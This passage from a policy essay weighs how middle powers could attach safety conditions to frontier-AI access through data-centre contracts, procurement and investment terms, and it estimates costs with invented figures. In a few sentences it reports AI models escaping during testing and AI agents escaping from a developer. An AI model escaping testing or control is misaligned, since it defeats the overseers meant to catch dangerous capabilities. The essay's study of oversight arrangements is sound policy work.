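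Washington has started to make such hedging harder. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the State Department warned that countries cannot be trusted members of Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The warning was about China's cooperation organisation, which Kazakhstan joined three weeks after its minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica. American officials could give the same warning about a middle-power coalition that restricted trade with American companies.

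The United States and China also dealt with the danger by talking to each other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that their new channel for reporting AI incidents has no agreed threshold for use and gives no one else a role in verification. Leicht could fairly cite this as support, since twenty governments asked for an institution but the two that matter most set up a private channel.

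The companies responded more than Washington did, at least on paper. Ten of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to make some of the promised tests independent and to shut down systems that go wrong. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to Arab48, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

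The events of September weaken Leicht's claim that safety is a losing political issue for middle powers, and they suggest that some developers will accept modest requests. They barely affect his doubts about coercing Washington. A plan that relies on developers keeping promises they have already made therefore looks much more realistic than one that requires a trade war.

### One clause in a data-centre contract

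A state could pursue the more modest aim through the deals it already makes for access. Suppose that a government offers a developer land and 200 megawatts of power for ten years. An invented clause in the contract might read:

> The company shall not run a new frontier model at this site until an agreed independent evaluator has tested it for dangerous capabilities. The company shall give the government a summary of the results and report serious incidents within three days. The government may refuse a model that fails.

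The host country would need someone else to test the model, because few ministries have the staff and no developer would willingly hand its model to a foreign government. The British AI Security Institute could run the tests under the developer's security rules, perhaps with an official from the host country present. The US government would be more likely to tolerate this if the contract also allowed testing by the US testing body.

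It would be harder to verify that the tested model was the one running in the building. An electricity meter shows how heavily the chips are being used but not what software they are running. An auditor would have to compare the operator's software records with an identifier for the tested version, and the contract would have to specify how large an update must be to require a new test. Incident reports would depend even more on the company's honesty, so the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be worse than the embarrassment of reporting it.

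Some invented numbers, which ignore inflation and interest, show what refusal would cost each side.

- The host expects $100 million a year from taxes, land and electricity, or $1 billion over the contract.
- Testing and waiting cost the developer $30 million a year, or $300 million.
- Before construction starts, moving to another country costs the developer $100 million in delay.

If a rival host offers a similar site without the clause, the developer saves $200 million by leaving. The first government loses $1 billion, so it will probably drop the clause. The rival gains the whole $1 billion but bears only a small part of any extra danger, so it might undercut a clause it would support in a UN speech. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the September call. It also has cheap electricity and an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, Business Standard reports, so a developer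 unhappy with Kenya's terms could build there instead.

The developer has a weaker bargaining position after it has built the data centre, because moving might then cost it billions. But a government that adds conditions at that stage will frighten future investors, so it has to ask for the clause at the start, when the developer can leave most cheaply.

Hosts could solve much of this problem by accepting the same test. A developer uses one model in many places, so ten governments don't each need their own evaluation. If ten sites shared the annual cost of $30 million, each would account for $3 million a year, or $30 million over a ten-year contract. Leaving would cost $100 million, so the developer would no longer leave to avoid the test. The extra cost would be even smaller for a company that already permits independent testing under the Paris call, but a host would be asking Google or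 Meta for something new.

The right to refuse a model is a greater burden on everyone. If one host refused a model, the developer could still serve the same customers from Texas, perhaps with slower responses, while the host's data centre stood partly idle. A single host would therefore get mostly information from the clause, and only a large group of hosts could delay a release. Even a large group would not catch a model that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, unless the clause also covered the places where companies train and test.

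Procurement avoids some of the undercutting. If India's health ministry buys only tested models, Brazil cannot take that customer away by setting lower standards. The developer has to accept the condition or lose the sale. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, whose argument PYMNTS summarises, would apply this idea to the combined markets of India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members, making access depend on independent audits and testing before deployment.

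The buyer gets the product later or pays more for it. If a hospital waits six months for a better diagnostic model, patients may die in the meantime. Officials might also turn to an untested open model with weaker safeguards, so the procurement rule would have to cover such models too.

A fund like the UAE's MGX would want to know that AI agents had escaped from a company it partly owns, if only because the news could affect the value of its stake. It could therefore serve its own interest by making prompt incident reports a condition of new investment. This would do less for safety than a test, especially if the fund kept the reports secret, but it fits what the Gulf states have been willing to bargain for.

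### What wider access would do to the risk

If these states win access, frontier AI could arrive sooner. More data centres give developers more computing power, and more paying customers help them finance the next model. As a rough illustration, if the computing power a developer uses to train its best model triples each year, an extra 1% of computing power would bring a model of a given size forward by about three days, and an extra 10% by about a month. The real effect would be smaller if the developer could have built the same capacity elsewhere, or used the new site only to serve customers.

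On these assumptions, a Kenyan data centre would hardly affect the speed of the race, but several campuses as large as the UAE's might. Gulf investment in the developers could also matter, because they can spend the money on chips anywhere. A month matters if safety researchers are close to solving a problem, but it is short compared with the delay that even one major developer could choose for itself.

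Access could also give governments a stake in faster AI development, as the Gulf's investments and Jones's model both suggest. If safety advocates help a government win a hosting deal, that government may be less willing to refuse an AI model five years later.

More sites would mean more work for inspectors, because someone in each country would have to guard the chips, check who uses them and notice any unauthorised training run. Still, twenty campuses run by the same four American companies may be easier to supervise than twenty national projects with their own staff and software. A country shut out of the American system might also build on Chinese open models, which no outside supervisor would control.

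In June, Anthropic switched off its best models in response to an American order. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) concludes from this that frontier AI matters so much, and Washington is so unreliable, that a country that wants to stay sovereign has to take the even more expensive course of building its own. Secure access might remove some of that pressure, which could keep a third or fourth group of developers out of the race. Any agreement on restraint would have to include each new developer.

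Excluding states from powerful AI also has dangers. Leicht warns that an uneven spread of the technology could set off conflicts between states that think they have a temporary advantage and states that fear losing their chance. Countries important to the chip supply might even try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough, which he regards as a source of instability. Using that threat to obtain restraint would be dangerous because the countries making it could wreck their own economies, though a supporter of the middle-power agreement might regard it as useful leverage.

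Access would help most where it taught governments to judge the danger for themselves. Officials who had watched a model break out of a test would not have to rely on other people's warnings. They could also protect hospitals and power grids sooner, which they would want to do even if no other country cooperated. Some might conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and ask for faster access. That would set back advocates of restraint, but those advocates should also take it seriously as evidence.

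The form of access therefore matters a lot. Giving Kenyan or Brazilian specialists places in a testing institute would add almost nothing to a developer's computing power, and their governments would keep the expertise if a supplier later cut them off. A hosted model for clinics would earn its developer some revenue, but the developer would keep control of the model, which it would lose by releasing downloadable weights.
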